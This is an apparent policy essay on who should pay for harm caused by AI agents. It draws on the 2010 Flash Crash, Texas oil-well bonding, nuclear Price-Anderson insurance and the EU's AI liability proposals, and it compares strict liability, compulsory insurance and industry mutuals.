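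An exchange that sees every order may still not know what the orders are for. Sarao's orders passed through the exchange's computers for years, and he was arrested almost five years after the crash. An exchange can also see what a program does without necessarily seeing its code, so it would have trouble predicting how the program would act in new conditions. If the exchange's members were no longer liable, they would take the precautions that the exchange could check and neglect the rest, much as a fully insured deployer would. If they stayed liable alongside the exchange, liability would still have to be divided, with one more party to include.

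The harm also spread beyond the exchange where it began. Traders who buy in one market and sell in another normally keep E-mini and share prices in line. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash*, found signs that this trading broke down on 6 May, leaving the large seller dependent on the buyers in a single market. No single exchange could see all of this. CME Group's Chicago exchange traded futures, not Accenture shares. Strict liability would have made either CME Group pay for losses on exchanges it did not run or the stock exchanges pay for a shock that started in Chicago.

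Platform liability is probably the best arrangement for AI agents that meet on a single platform whose operator can set conditions of entry and remove members. It doesn't help with agents that meet on the open internet, which has no operator to sue. Strict liability might even push agents there, if platforms raised fees to cover the risk and deployers could avoid them by leaving. A platform must also be able to pay damages. In the period Aldrich and colleagues studied, the E-mini contracts traded in a day were often worth more than $200 billion, so even a small error across the whole market could produce losses larger than the exchange's own assets.

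## Texas oil wells and firms too small to pay for the harm they cause

An exchange might run out of money after an extreme market error, but a small firm in a dangerous trade may be unable to pay for even one accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this inability to pay changes how a party that might cause harm behaves.

### Assets smaller than the harm

Write A for the firm's assets and H for the harm. The most the firm can lose is the smaller of the two, min(A, H). Under strict liability, it therefore chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

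c(x) + p(x) min(A, H)

If A is at least as large as H, this is the same sum as before. If A is smaller, the firm takes only as much care as would be right for a harm of A.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) gives an example with three possible levels of care, in which an accident causes 100 of harm. The last column below adds the case of a firm with only 50 in assets.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Total cost to a firm with assets of 100 | Total cost to a firm with assets of 50 |
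|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 14 | 10 |

The richer firm chooses moderate care, which is also best for society. The poorer firm takes no care, because moderate care costs 3 and saves it only 2.5. Moderate care saves a firm more than it costs only if the firm has assets of more than 60.

Negligence works better for poor firms. If the legal standard is moderate care, a firm can spend 3 to meet it or face a 15% chance of losing everything it has, so it takes care as long as its assets exceed 20. The court must still forecast the risk to set that standard.

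### Why thinly funded firms enter dangerous work

Suppose one job in this trade is worth 10 to whoever does it. Even with the best care the job costs society 13, so nobody should do it, and the firm with assets of 100 turns it down. The firm with assets of 50 expects to bear a cost of only 7.5, so it accepts the job, takes no care and gains 2.5. The full expected cost without care is 15, so society is 5 worse off.

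When a job is worth doing, the poorer firm can undercut the richer one, because it breaks even at a price of 7.5, while a firm that expects to pay for its accidents needs 13. Judson Boomhower's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), extends Shavell's model to firms of different sizes and shows that this advantage can keep small firms in business even where large ones produce more cheaply. Large firms also find it harder to escape their liabilities. If a firm runs many wells and accidents at them are independent, income from the wells without accidents can pay for the harm caused by the others.

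Owners can also keep a firm poor on purpose. They can put each risky project in a separate subsidiary, pay out the profits as dividends, or borrow against the firm's assets from lenders who rank ahead of accident victims.

Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins argued in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) that American companies had responded to liability in this way. The number of small firms in dangerous industries grew during the 1970s, as liability for slow-acting hazards such as workplace carcinogens was enforced more aggressively. Ringleb and Wiggins also found that large firms tended to rely on small firms with few assets for inputs that were dangerous to make. These patterns fit the theory, but Boomhower points out that dangerous industries may differ from safe ones in other ways that affect the size of firms.

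### What happened when Texas required bonds

Texas oil and gas provides better evidence because a new rule took effect for different firms in different months. About 5,300 companies reported production there in 2001, most of them with revenue below $1 million. A well that has stopped producing can contaminate groundwater unless its owner plugs it with cement. Texas already required owners to plug these wells, but a firm could go out of business first and leave an "orphan well" for the state to plug with public money. According to Boomhower, the small firms that together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas left almost all of the orphan wells. In 2001 and 2002, the state failed to collect about two-thirds of the penalties it imposed on the industry, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

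In June 2001 the legislature passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond. About 97% of the firms that posted one bought it from an insurer or a bank, which promised to pay the state up to a fixed sum if the firm disappeared and left environmental costs behind. A firm with up to ten wells needed a bond of at most $25,000. Insurers typically charged between 1% and 2.5% of that sum a year, or $250 to $625. A firm with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay 15%, or $3,750, and also have to put up collateral.

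In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) measured the rule's effects by using its staggered start. From March 2002, each firm had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, and its renewal month depended on when it had first registered. Boomhower could compare firms that renewed just before the rule began with firms that renewed just after. Over the following year, some firms already had bonds while others had not yet reached their renewal date, so Boomhower could also compare the two groups' output in the same month, at the same oil price.

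The rule drove out 5% to 7% of producers within a year, in addition to the roughly 10% that would have left anyway. Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* gives figures by size for firms that had been producing since before 1997. Between 2001 and 2002, the share leaving rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth of these firms and from 7.0% to 7.1% among the largest fifth.

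Firms that left had broken water-protection rules 42% more often per well than firms that stayed, according to the 2015 version of the study. Other operators took over about 88% of the leases held by the firms that left. Among the smallest 80% of producers, those that stayed cut output by about 5%, but the largest producers did not, so the state's total production changed little.

Environmental damage also fell. Firms that closed together left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Allowing for the number of leases each firm ran, Boomhower estimates that the rate fell by 65%. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 24%. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that this decline came from small drillers, and that violations by large drillers did not change meaningfully. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the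 pressure in a well, fell by 69%.

The evidence that the rule made firms leave is stronger than the evidence that it reduced pollution. Departures jumped when the twelve-month rollout began and dropped when it ended, which is hard to explain except by the rule. The pollution estimates compare several years before the law with several years after, so other changes in the industry may explain part of the improvement. Boomhower found no other new Texas regulation that seemed likely to matter, and used nearby Louisiana as a check. Compared with Louisiana, blowouts fell by an estimated 51%, but the margin of error includes falls from about 5% to nearly 100%. It would be surprising if a $25,000 bond had prevented most blowouts, since a bad one can cost tens of millions of dollars.

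The fall in orphan wells is easier to believe, even though the bonds were small compared with the harm these wells cause. Boomhower puts the average harm at about $120,000 per orphan well, mostly from contaminated groundwater, but warns that the figure is rough. The basic bond was $2 per foot of depth, or about $6,600 for an average well. The state estimated that plugging a well also cost $2 per foot, so an insurer that covered a firm with two or three wells stood to lose the full cost of plugging them if the firm walked away. That gave the insurer good reason to charge an unreliable firm a lot or refuse to cover it.

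Texas had already told every producer what to do and knew roughly what the work would cost. The bonds are therefore good evidence that a financial guarantee can make firms with little money carry out a known duty, but much weaker evidence that it would lead firms to discover and prevent harms no regulator has foreseen.

### When compulsory cover restores care

Compulsory insurance can give a poor firm the same incentives as a rich one if the insurer can observe the firm's care and the cover is large enough. Suppose the firm with assets of 50 must insure the other 50 of harm. An insurer that can observe its care charges a premium of 7.5 for no care, 5 for moderate care and 4 for high care. Adding the cost of care and the firm's own expected payment gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, the same as for the richer firm. The poorer firm now takes moderate care and turns down the job worth 10.

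If the insurer cannot observe care, the firm gets no discount for taking care, so it takes none. The insurer expects this and charges 7.5, which brings the firm's total cost to 15. The requirement still keeps the firm from taking the job worth 10, but it also keeps the firm from taking a job worth 14, which would have been worth doing with moderate care at a cost of 13. Care may even fall below its uninsured level, because the firm pays the premium out of its assets and so has less left to lose in an accident. Boomhower credits this result to Shavell (2005).

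Too little cover causes a different problem. If the law requires cover of only 15, the firm and its insurer together have 65 at stake, which is just enough to make moderate care worthwhile. But the firm's total cost is only 9.5, so it still accepts the job worth 10 that costs society 13. In this example, modest cover is enough to correct the level of care but not the number of firms that enter. Most real precautions come in finer steps, so when cover is less than the possible harm, firms will usually take too little care as well.

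Insurers in Texas could learn a good deal about their customers from the state regulator's detailed compliance records, and they could also check a firm's credit and ask for collateral. Some evidence comes from underground storage tanks, whose owners can also leave pollution behind. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther found in 2011 that leaks from these tanks fell in seven American states after owners had to buy private insurance, though their data covered whole states rather than individual firms.

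Whether cover is adequate can also change over time. Plugging a well now typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. It describes *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, in which Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. Idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not, and wells that went to small firms were especially likely to stay unplugged.

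A large company can therefore avoid a clean-up bill by selling an old well to a firm that will never pay it. Some of these sales also serve to keep a weak well producing for longer, which a small firm with lower costs can do. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to remain in production.

### The complaint that bonds favour large firms

Small producers in Texas thought the bond rule would benefit their larger competitors. A 2002 newspaper column quoted by Boomhower warned that the rule could put "thousands of honest hardworking Mom and Pop operators out of business". Industry groups have made a similar objection to more recent proposals for higher bonds, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram.

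The theory is a partial answer to this complaint. With accurate premiums, the poorer firm in the example has a total cost of 13, the same as the richer one. It loses only the advantage of leaving other people to pay for its accidents. But real premiums also have to cover the insurer's expenses, and collateral ties up money that a small firm may badly need. If a state requires too much cover, these costs can close firms that would have operated safely.

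The Texas bond schedule favoured larger firms. A firm with ten wells could post a $25,000 bond, or $2,500 per well, while a firm with 1,000 wells could post $250,000, or $250 per well. Boomhower thinks this made little difference to safe firms because their premiums were so low.

It is harder to tell how many careful firms the rule drove out. About 22% of the firms that left had plugging costs above twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5% of those that stayed. Most of the firms that left therefore did not face costs that high, and some of their owners may have decided that a small profit no longer justified the cost of a bond.

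### A small company running AI agents

The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* argues that many companies that deploy AI could do far more harm than they can pay for, and that this may be true even of the laboratories that develop the models.

A company with $2 million in assets might run agents that could cause $200 million of harm. If a monitoring system costing $50,000 a year cut the yearly chance of that harm from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm a year. But the company's own expected payments would fall by only $10,000 a year, so it would not buy the system. If the law required it to carry $10 million of insurance, and the insurer could check for the system and adjust the premium, the system would save the company $60,000 a year in premiums and expected payments, and the company would buy it. It would still reject an equally effective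 precaution that cost $100,000 a year. Insurance far below the possible harm can therefore lead a company to take cheap precautions, but not all the worthwhile ones.

Insurers would probably find AI agents harder to assess than oil wells. The memo cites rapid development, scarce data on past losses and safety practices that outsiders cannot easily check. An insurer might charge two developers the same premium even if only one tests its models rigorously, so the careful developer would subsidise the careless one. To assess the risk of harm from interactions between agents, the insurer would also need to know which other firms' agents its customer's agents deal with.

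The memo recommends familiar remedies: insurers can make customers pay part of each loss, base premiums on their past losses, and inspect their safety practices. The first does little good if the customer has no money, so inspection would matter most for small deployers.

A small oil company usually has few wells, which limits the damage it can do, but a small software company can run thousands of agents at once. If the agents are copies of the same system, they may all fail together, so having many of them does not protect the company the way having many independent wells protects a large oil producer.

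The law could also hold a richer party liable for harm the small company causes. Shavell lists this remedy, vicarious liability, alongside minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties. It applies to a party with some control over the one that cannot pay, which for AI could be the developer that supplies the model. The developer would then have less to gain by leaving dangerous uses to customers with no money. Vicarious liability would work poorly for models that anyone can download, because their developers have little control over who deploys them.

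Compulsory cover is a form of ex ante regulation, since a firm must have it before it starts work. Texas could base the size of the bond on the depth of the well and refuse to renew the licence of a firm that did not post one. A company that runs AI agents usually has no comparable licence. To decide how much cover to require, the state would also need some estimate of how much harm the agents could do, even if insurers estimated the probability of harm and chose the precautions.

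## Nuclear power and compulsory insurance against disasters

Texas knew roughly what it costs to plug a well, but nobody could say what a bad nuclear accident would cost when American companies began planning reactors in the 1950s. Insurers would sell only $60 million of cover. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress promised $500 million of federal money on top of the private insurance and capped liability for any one accident at the total, $560 million. The law was meant to ensure that victims had money to claim and to remove the threat of enormous lawsuits that kept private companies out of the business, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

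The amount of cover depended on what insurers and the government would supply, so Congress did not have to estimate how much harm a reactor could do.

### Who pays after a reactor accident

Industry money has since replaced the federal promise for large reactors. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current rules, which require each site to carry $500 million of private liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident does more damage than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The law calls these payments retrospective premiums because owners pay them only after an accident. The 95 reactors in the scheme can raise $15.0 billion in premiums. A 5% surcharge and the insurance bring the total to about $16.3 billion.

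Liability ends there. Congress has committed to considering further help for victims, but the Act does not say where the money would come from. The costs of an accident at a single reactor would be divided as follows.

| Damage to the public | The site's insurer pays | Owners pay, per reactor | Left to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $400 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $100 million | Nothing |
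| $90 billion | $500 million | $165.9 million | About $74 billion |

To protect owners' finances, the law limits the levy to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the owners would need about four years to pay for the $10 billion accident.

In that accident, the levy is $100 million, or 1% of the damage, on every reactor in the country, including the one that failed. This is the same problem as with the three deployers, but with 95 reactors instead of three firms. Once damage exceeds the insured sum, a precaution that prevents $100 of harm saves the owner of a single reactor about $1. The levy compensates victims well, but it gives an operator very little reason to be careful.

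### Why only the operator pays

Many companies design, build, supply and finance a reactor. Under Price-Anderson, the operator must assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public, and after a severe release of radiation it must also waive most of its legal defences. The operator's insurance covers the other companies too. Brown (2021), writing for a group of energy contractors, calls this the "omnibus" feature and adds that a single federal court handles all the claims.

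A victim therefore doesn't have to find out whether a valve failed because of its maker, its installer or the operator's staff, and after a severe release she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. She must still prove that radiation caused her illness, which is difficult for a cancer with many other possible causes.

Making the operator alone liable also makes the risk easier to insure. Suppose insurers will risk $500 million on one site. If the operator, the designer and the builder all needed their own cover, a single accident could trigger all three policies, so insurers could offer each company only about $167 million. If only the operator needs cover, insurers can put the whole $500 million into one policy. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, so insurers don't also have to pay for the same accident under those policies.

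Companies that do not run reactors value this protection highly. In July 2026, Japanese lenders were holding up a $40 billion project to build small reactors in Tennessee and Alabama because they feared liability for a meltdown, according to nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. American officials had assured them they would owe nothing, but had not put this in writing.

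A designer who cannot be held liable has less reason to design carefully. This may not matter much for reactors, because an operator buys very few of them, at enormous expense, and can inspect what it is buying. The regulator also examines the design.

### What victims received at Three Mile Island and Fukushima

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million of cover, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They advanced living expenses to families who had left the area, paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action for economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million. Arceneaux and colleagues divide this into $42 million for claimants and $29 million in expenses. The insurers therefore spent 69 cents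 on expenses for each dollar of compensation, which is less than in ordinary accident suits.

The insurance was enough at Three Mile Island because little radiation escaped. No American accident has yet led to a levy on reactor owners, so nobody knows how well a levy would work.

Japanese law made nuclear operators strictly liable without limit, but required only ¥120 billion of cover per site, then worth about $1.5 billion. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors released radiation at the same time. Damages paid to the public have passed $90 billion, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power, could not have paid this and survived. The state set up a fund to supply the money, which the company and Japan's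 other nuclear operators are to repay over many years. In 2012 the state also took a majority of the company's voting shares.

So Japan introduced a levy similar to the American one, but only after the accident. Unlimited liability had not produced more money for victims. The American cap would not have been enough either, since the Congressional Research Service calculates that it would be $47.8 billion for an accident involving three reactors at one site, about half of what Japanese victims have received.

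### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay the full cost of the accidents they might cause. Supporters reply that victims can count on quick compensation and that the scheme has cost taxpayers almost nothing. Both can be right, because a government that promises to consider paying for a disaster bears a cost even in years when no disaster happens.

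Suppose the worst accident at a reactor would do $100 billion of harm, which is $83.7 billion above the cap. If the chance of that accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap gives the industry a subsidy of $837,000 a year in expected costs for that reactor. That is a little less than the $1.1 million average premium that a site with one reactor paid for private cover in 2025. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the subsidy is $8.37 million a year, so its size depends on a forecast of how likely the accident is.

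It is less clear that the cap makes operators careless. A company with $10 billion in assets would go bankrupt long before it had paid for a $100 billion accident, so removing the cap would barely change how much it stands to lose. As the table shows, the equal levy weakens the operator's incentive to prevent accidents much more, and would do so even without a cap. The cap probably has more effect on how many reactors companies build and how close to cities they put them. The industry still regards the cap as a condition of building more reactors. In 2021 the NRC recommended that Congress extend the Act for only ten years because new types of reactor were coming (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act*, 2021), but in 2024 Congress extended it for forty.

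Even without liability, an operator would have a strong reason to avoid a meltdown. The clean-up at Three Mile Island took about twelve years and cost around $973 million, nearly 14 times what the insurers paid for claims and litigation. A ruined reactor also produces no electricity for its owner to sell.

### Insurers, rival operators and government inspectors

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, writes all the liability policies for American reactors. Trout (2025) describes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* how ANI's nuclear engineers regularly inspect plants and give each one an engineering rating that affects its premium. ANI has no competitors for this cover, so it can pay to make plants safer without then losing their business to a rival.

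Operators also watch one another. Their second insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), is a mutual, meaning that its customers own it, and it covers damage to their plants. NEIL requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that inspects plants and spreads good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which INPO warned a utility about its plant and the managers did nothing. INPO then showed the warnings to the utility's board and to the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

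INPO got its way partly by telling the regulator, and the utility's board would probably have listened less closely if the NRC had lacked the power to close the plant. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, and Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives insurers much of the credit. Insurers may deserve some of it, but all American plants had both insurance and government inspectors. Without a staggered start like that of the Texas bond rule, researchers cannot separate the two effects.

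Liability has never replaced regulation in the nuclear industry. An operator needs a licence, and the NRC approves the design, sets staffing rules and inspects the plant while it runs. It tightened its requirements after the terrorist attacks of September 2001 and again after Fukushima. After Three Mile Island it worried that owners might be unable to afford a clean-up, and it now also requires them to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for the site itself.

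The NRC is now loosening many of its rules under a 2025 order from President Trump, though reactors would still need licences. In July 2026 it proposed what may be the biggest change to reactor licensing in a generation, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table* (Martucci, 2026) describes a later proposal to reduce reporting of non-emergency events and allow more flexible staffing of control rooms.

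### Trout's proposal for AI developers

Trout's 2024 paper proposes a similar arrangement for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It would apply to "critical AI occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon), or the target (such as a power grid).

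The developer would be strictly liable for these events, and nobody else would be liable. The law would cap this liability and require insurance. A developer could still argue that a victim wrongfully caused the accident or failed to limit the damage, but it would lose most other defences based on the victim's conduct or on its own care.

Trout defends the cap by arguing that a company's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, gives the developer more to lose than unlimited liability does. This fits what happened to Tokyo Electric Power. Trout also thinks a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. That is a guess, and doing less may be the right response to a risk of that size.

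The proposal makes insurance compulsory partly because developers could do more harm than they can pay for. The company that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. A premium makes such a company pay before any harm occurs, based on someone else's estimate of the risk.

The proposal therefore depends on whether insurers can estimate rare disasters. Trout's 2026 article cites nuclear insurance as evidence that they can. In the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), while the latest government report put the rate at once in 20,000. Trout judges that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, but whether they did depends on what counts as serious. Roughly a hundred American reactors have run for the 47 years since Three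 Mile Island without another meltdown. Counting Three Mile Island, that is one meltdown in more than 4,500 reactor-years, which is proportionally closer to the government's figure. Reactors have also become safer, so the insurers may have been right about 1970s plants.

In the 2024 paper, Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter rules, which should make it easier for the state to regulate well later. Trout does not expect insurance to replace regulation.

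### An insurer owned by AI companies

Insurers are unlikely to offer enough cover on their own. Drawing on conversations with insurers, Trout (2025) estimates that a few might sell a developer some hundreds of millions of dollars of catastrophe cover at 6% to 10% of the insured sum a year. At that rate, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, whereas a nuclear site with one reactor pays $1.1 million for $500 million of cover. Trout expects the supply of AI catastrophe cover to fail above about $500 million. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors in its 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (reported in Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

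The 2025 article nevertheless proposes that a few leading developers each carry at least $2 billion in insurance. Their policies could not exclude weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure or the systemic risks of deploying AI agents widely. Developers could not use a "captive", an insurer that they own and that covers only them. Trout thinks a cheaper rule requiring many AI firms to carry about $100 million each would do little good, because insurers would wait for losses before studying the risk.

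In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (September 2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani proposed that leading AI companies form a mutual insurer like NEIL. It would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that ordinary lawsuits do these things badly, because courts are slow and most cases end in a settlement drafted by lawyers instead of an expert investigation. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, had set out the basic terms in January. Members would pay according to their risk and level of activity, and no single company would control the board. If the companies refused to cooperate, the government could require them to have insurance and push commercial insurers into a joint pool like ANI, which would probably charge more than the mutual.

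A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would know more about AI than an ordinary insurer, because its members employ most of the experts. But NEIL's members are electricity companies, many of which sell power in different regions and lose little by showing each other how they run a plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods, so they might share less, or agree on standards that suit them all.

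There are also very few AI developers to share a levy. Five developers would each have to pay $3 billion to raise the $15 billion that the levy on 95 reactors could bring in. In a Lawfare article, Benjamin Gil Friedman has proposed making developers jointly liable for catastrophic damages that one of them cannot pay, which would give each a reason to watch the others. But a disaster at one company could frighten investors away from all of them just when they had to pay. After a reactor accident, by contrast, the other owners can usually keep selling electricity.

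### How far AI agents resemble reactors

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to advanced AI among the industries it examines. It acknowledges the objection that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, and replies that it is comparing AI to civilian nuclear power. But civilian reactors have those features too. The NRC knows where all of them are, and investigators can trace a leak to its source. Tran classes reactor accidents as low-complexity risks, even though their effects can last for decades, and sudden market collapses as high-complexity ones. Harm from many interacting AI agents would resemble a market collapse such as the Flash Crash more than a reactor accident such as Three Mile Island.

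Trout's proposal also places liability differently from Price-Anderson. A reactor's operator corresponds to the deployer of an AI system, and its designer to the developer. American nuclear law makes the operator pay and protects the designer. Trout would make the developer pay and protect the deployer, because deployers can do less to prevent harm as AI systems become more autonomous. This seems right for a model that helps someone make a weapon, but it is less convincing for harm caused by interactions between AI systems. The deployer decides which other agents its agents may deal with, how many copies to run and how much money they can spend, but if only the developer were liable, the deployer would pay nothing for harm caused by bad decisions.

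Exclusive liability also needs a single party to hold liable. If agents built on three companies' models combine to cause a blackout, the law must either pick one developer or divide the loss. A mutual that insured all three developers could pay the victims first and decide later whose premium should rise. Victims would still have trouble getting compensated if one of the models came from a foreign developer outside the mutual, or if its weights were free to download and nobody could tell who was running it.

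Even for reactors, which are easy to count, Congress had to decide what counts as one. A plant with six small reactors of 120 megawatts each counts as one reactor for the levy and would owe at most $165.9 million, while six large reactors would owe up to $995.6 million. With AI, a charge per model would be the same whether a deployer ran ten copies or ten million, and a charge per copy would require counting them. Trout suggests that the required cover could grow with a developer's activity, which is sensible but leaves open how to measure that activity.

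An AI developer may also lose much less in its own accident than a nuclear operator would. A meltdown destroys the operator's billion-dollar plant, so the operator has a strong reason to be careful even when liability is weak. An AI agent can do great damage to strangers without harming its developer's computers or models. The developer would lose customers and reputation only if people could tell which system was at fault.

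## The European Union's rules on who pays when AI causes harm

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) was an early official plan to make operators of dangerous AI systems strictly liable for harm and require them to carry insurance. American law treats nuclear power in much the same way, sending every claim after a reactor accident to the plant's operator. Parliament passed the resolution in October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. It asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law, and attached a draft.

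### Parliament's plan for operators

The draft in the European Parliament's resolution covered two kinds of operator. A "frontend operator" has some control over the risk of running an AI system and benefits from running it, as most deployers do. A "backend operator" continuously defines the system's features and supplies data and essential support, as a developer does when it keeps updating a model for its customers.

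Operators of high-risk systems would have been strictly liable, even if they had taken care or the system had acted on its own. For all other systems, courts would have presumed that operators were at fault unless the operators proved otherwise, for example by showing that they had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed every update.

The Commission would have kept the list of high-risk systems and reviewed it at least every six months, so officials would still have had to forecast which systems were dangerous. Parliament allowed for mistakes in these forecasts by also applying strict liability to any unlisted system that had caused repeated serious incidents. If the Commission then added that system to the list, the listing would have applied retroactively from the first proven incident.

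An operator would have paid at most €2 million for death or injury, and at most €1 million for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to a provable economic loss. All the victims of a single operation of the system would have shared these sums. If one operation injured 50 people who each lost €200,000, they would have received €40,000 each. The operator would therefore count a €10 million loss as €2 million, just as a firm with only €2 million in assets would.

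Operators of high-risk systems would have had to carry insurance up to these limits. The caps made a single accident easier to insure, but the draft did not define an "operation". An AI agent can carry out thousands of tasks a day, and if each counted as an operation, one flaw might have reached the cap many times over. Parliament knew that insurers had little data on AI. It opposed using public money to fill gaps in cover, but feared that without intervention, insurers would charge everyone the same high premium and lead operators to buy the cheapest policy. It asked the Commission to work with insurers on a better arrangement.

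Under Parliament's draft, multiple operators of a system would have been jointly and severally liable, with their final shares depending on how much control each had over the risk. If one of them had no money, the others would have covered its share. A court can probably judge how much control each party had more easily than how much of the harm each caused, at least when a developer and a deployer run one system together. But the rule applied only to operators of the same system. The draft did not explain how to divide a loss between operators of different systems, even though Parliament listed connections between AI systems among the reasons victims would struggle to trace a harm.

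### The Commission's narrower draft

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped people who sued under their own country's negligence law, whatever kind of damage they had suffered. A court could have ordered the developer or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence about it. If a defendant refused, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. The directive did not propose strict liability or compulsory insurance.

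The draft also made causation easier to prove. If a firm had carelessly let a delivery robot leave its permitted area and the robot had injured someone, the court would have presumed that the firm's carelessness led to what the robot did, unless the firm proved otherwise. A firm that had merely failed to file a document would not have faced this presumption, because the missing document is unlikely to have affected the robot.

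The victim would still have had to prove that the robot's behaviour injured her. This is usually easy with a single robot, but it may be the hardest part of the case when several systems react to one another, and the draft would not have made this proof easier.

The Commission had considered going further. In a public consultation that drew 233 responses, citizens, consumer organisations and academics strongly supported strict liability with compulsory insurance, while most businesses thought strict liability disproportionate. The Commission decided to wait, arguing that AI products able to endanger the public were not yet widely available and that national legal traditions differed. It promised to reconsider strict liability and insurance five years after the new rules took effect in national law. A lack of evidence is a good reason to delay safety rules, but a weaker reason to delay strict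 liability, because strict liability depends much less on officials' forecasts.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced plans in February 2025 to drop the draft, and the withdrawal became official that October, according to the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the official reason as "No foreseeable agreement".

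Both supporters and critics of the withdrawal said they wanted to avoid different rules in each country. Axel Voss, the German member who led Parliament's work on the draft, called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake" in an interview for *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission* (Kroet, 2025). He predicted that 27 different legal systems would suffocate European start-ups and benefit only the largest technology companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, argued that the directive itself would have produced fragmented rules, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025).

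Virkkunen's objection has some merit, because the draft directive left each country to define fault and damage and let it keep rules that favoured victims more. But without the directive those differences remain, and victims don't get its common rules on evidence, so the objection is a better argument for a more ambitious law than for no law.

Technology companies also argued that a new law on defective products already dealt with the problem. Parliament's consumer protection committee called the draft premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's official timeline, *AI liability directive*. In 2024, Parliament's research service had instead recommended widening the draft to cover general-purpose AI and other software.

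In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone argues that withdrawing the draft hurts victims more than businesses. The draft would have given victims access to evidence, but companies would have gained little because they would still have needed advice on every country's tort law. Frattone also criticises the draft for using vague tests, such as whether causation was excessively difficult to prove.

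Stanciuc (2026) reported in October, in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, that EU lawmakers had since split over whether to bring such rules back.

### Who is liable for defective software

Technology companies pointed to the new Product Liability Directive, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that first reach the market, or first go into commercial use, from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it took all reasonable care.

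Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. According to the directive's recitals, which help courts interpret it, an AI developer is a manufacturer. Volunteers who publish open-source software are exempt, but a company that builds their code into a commercial product is liable for defects in it.

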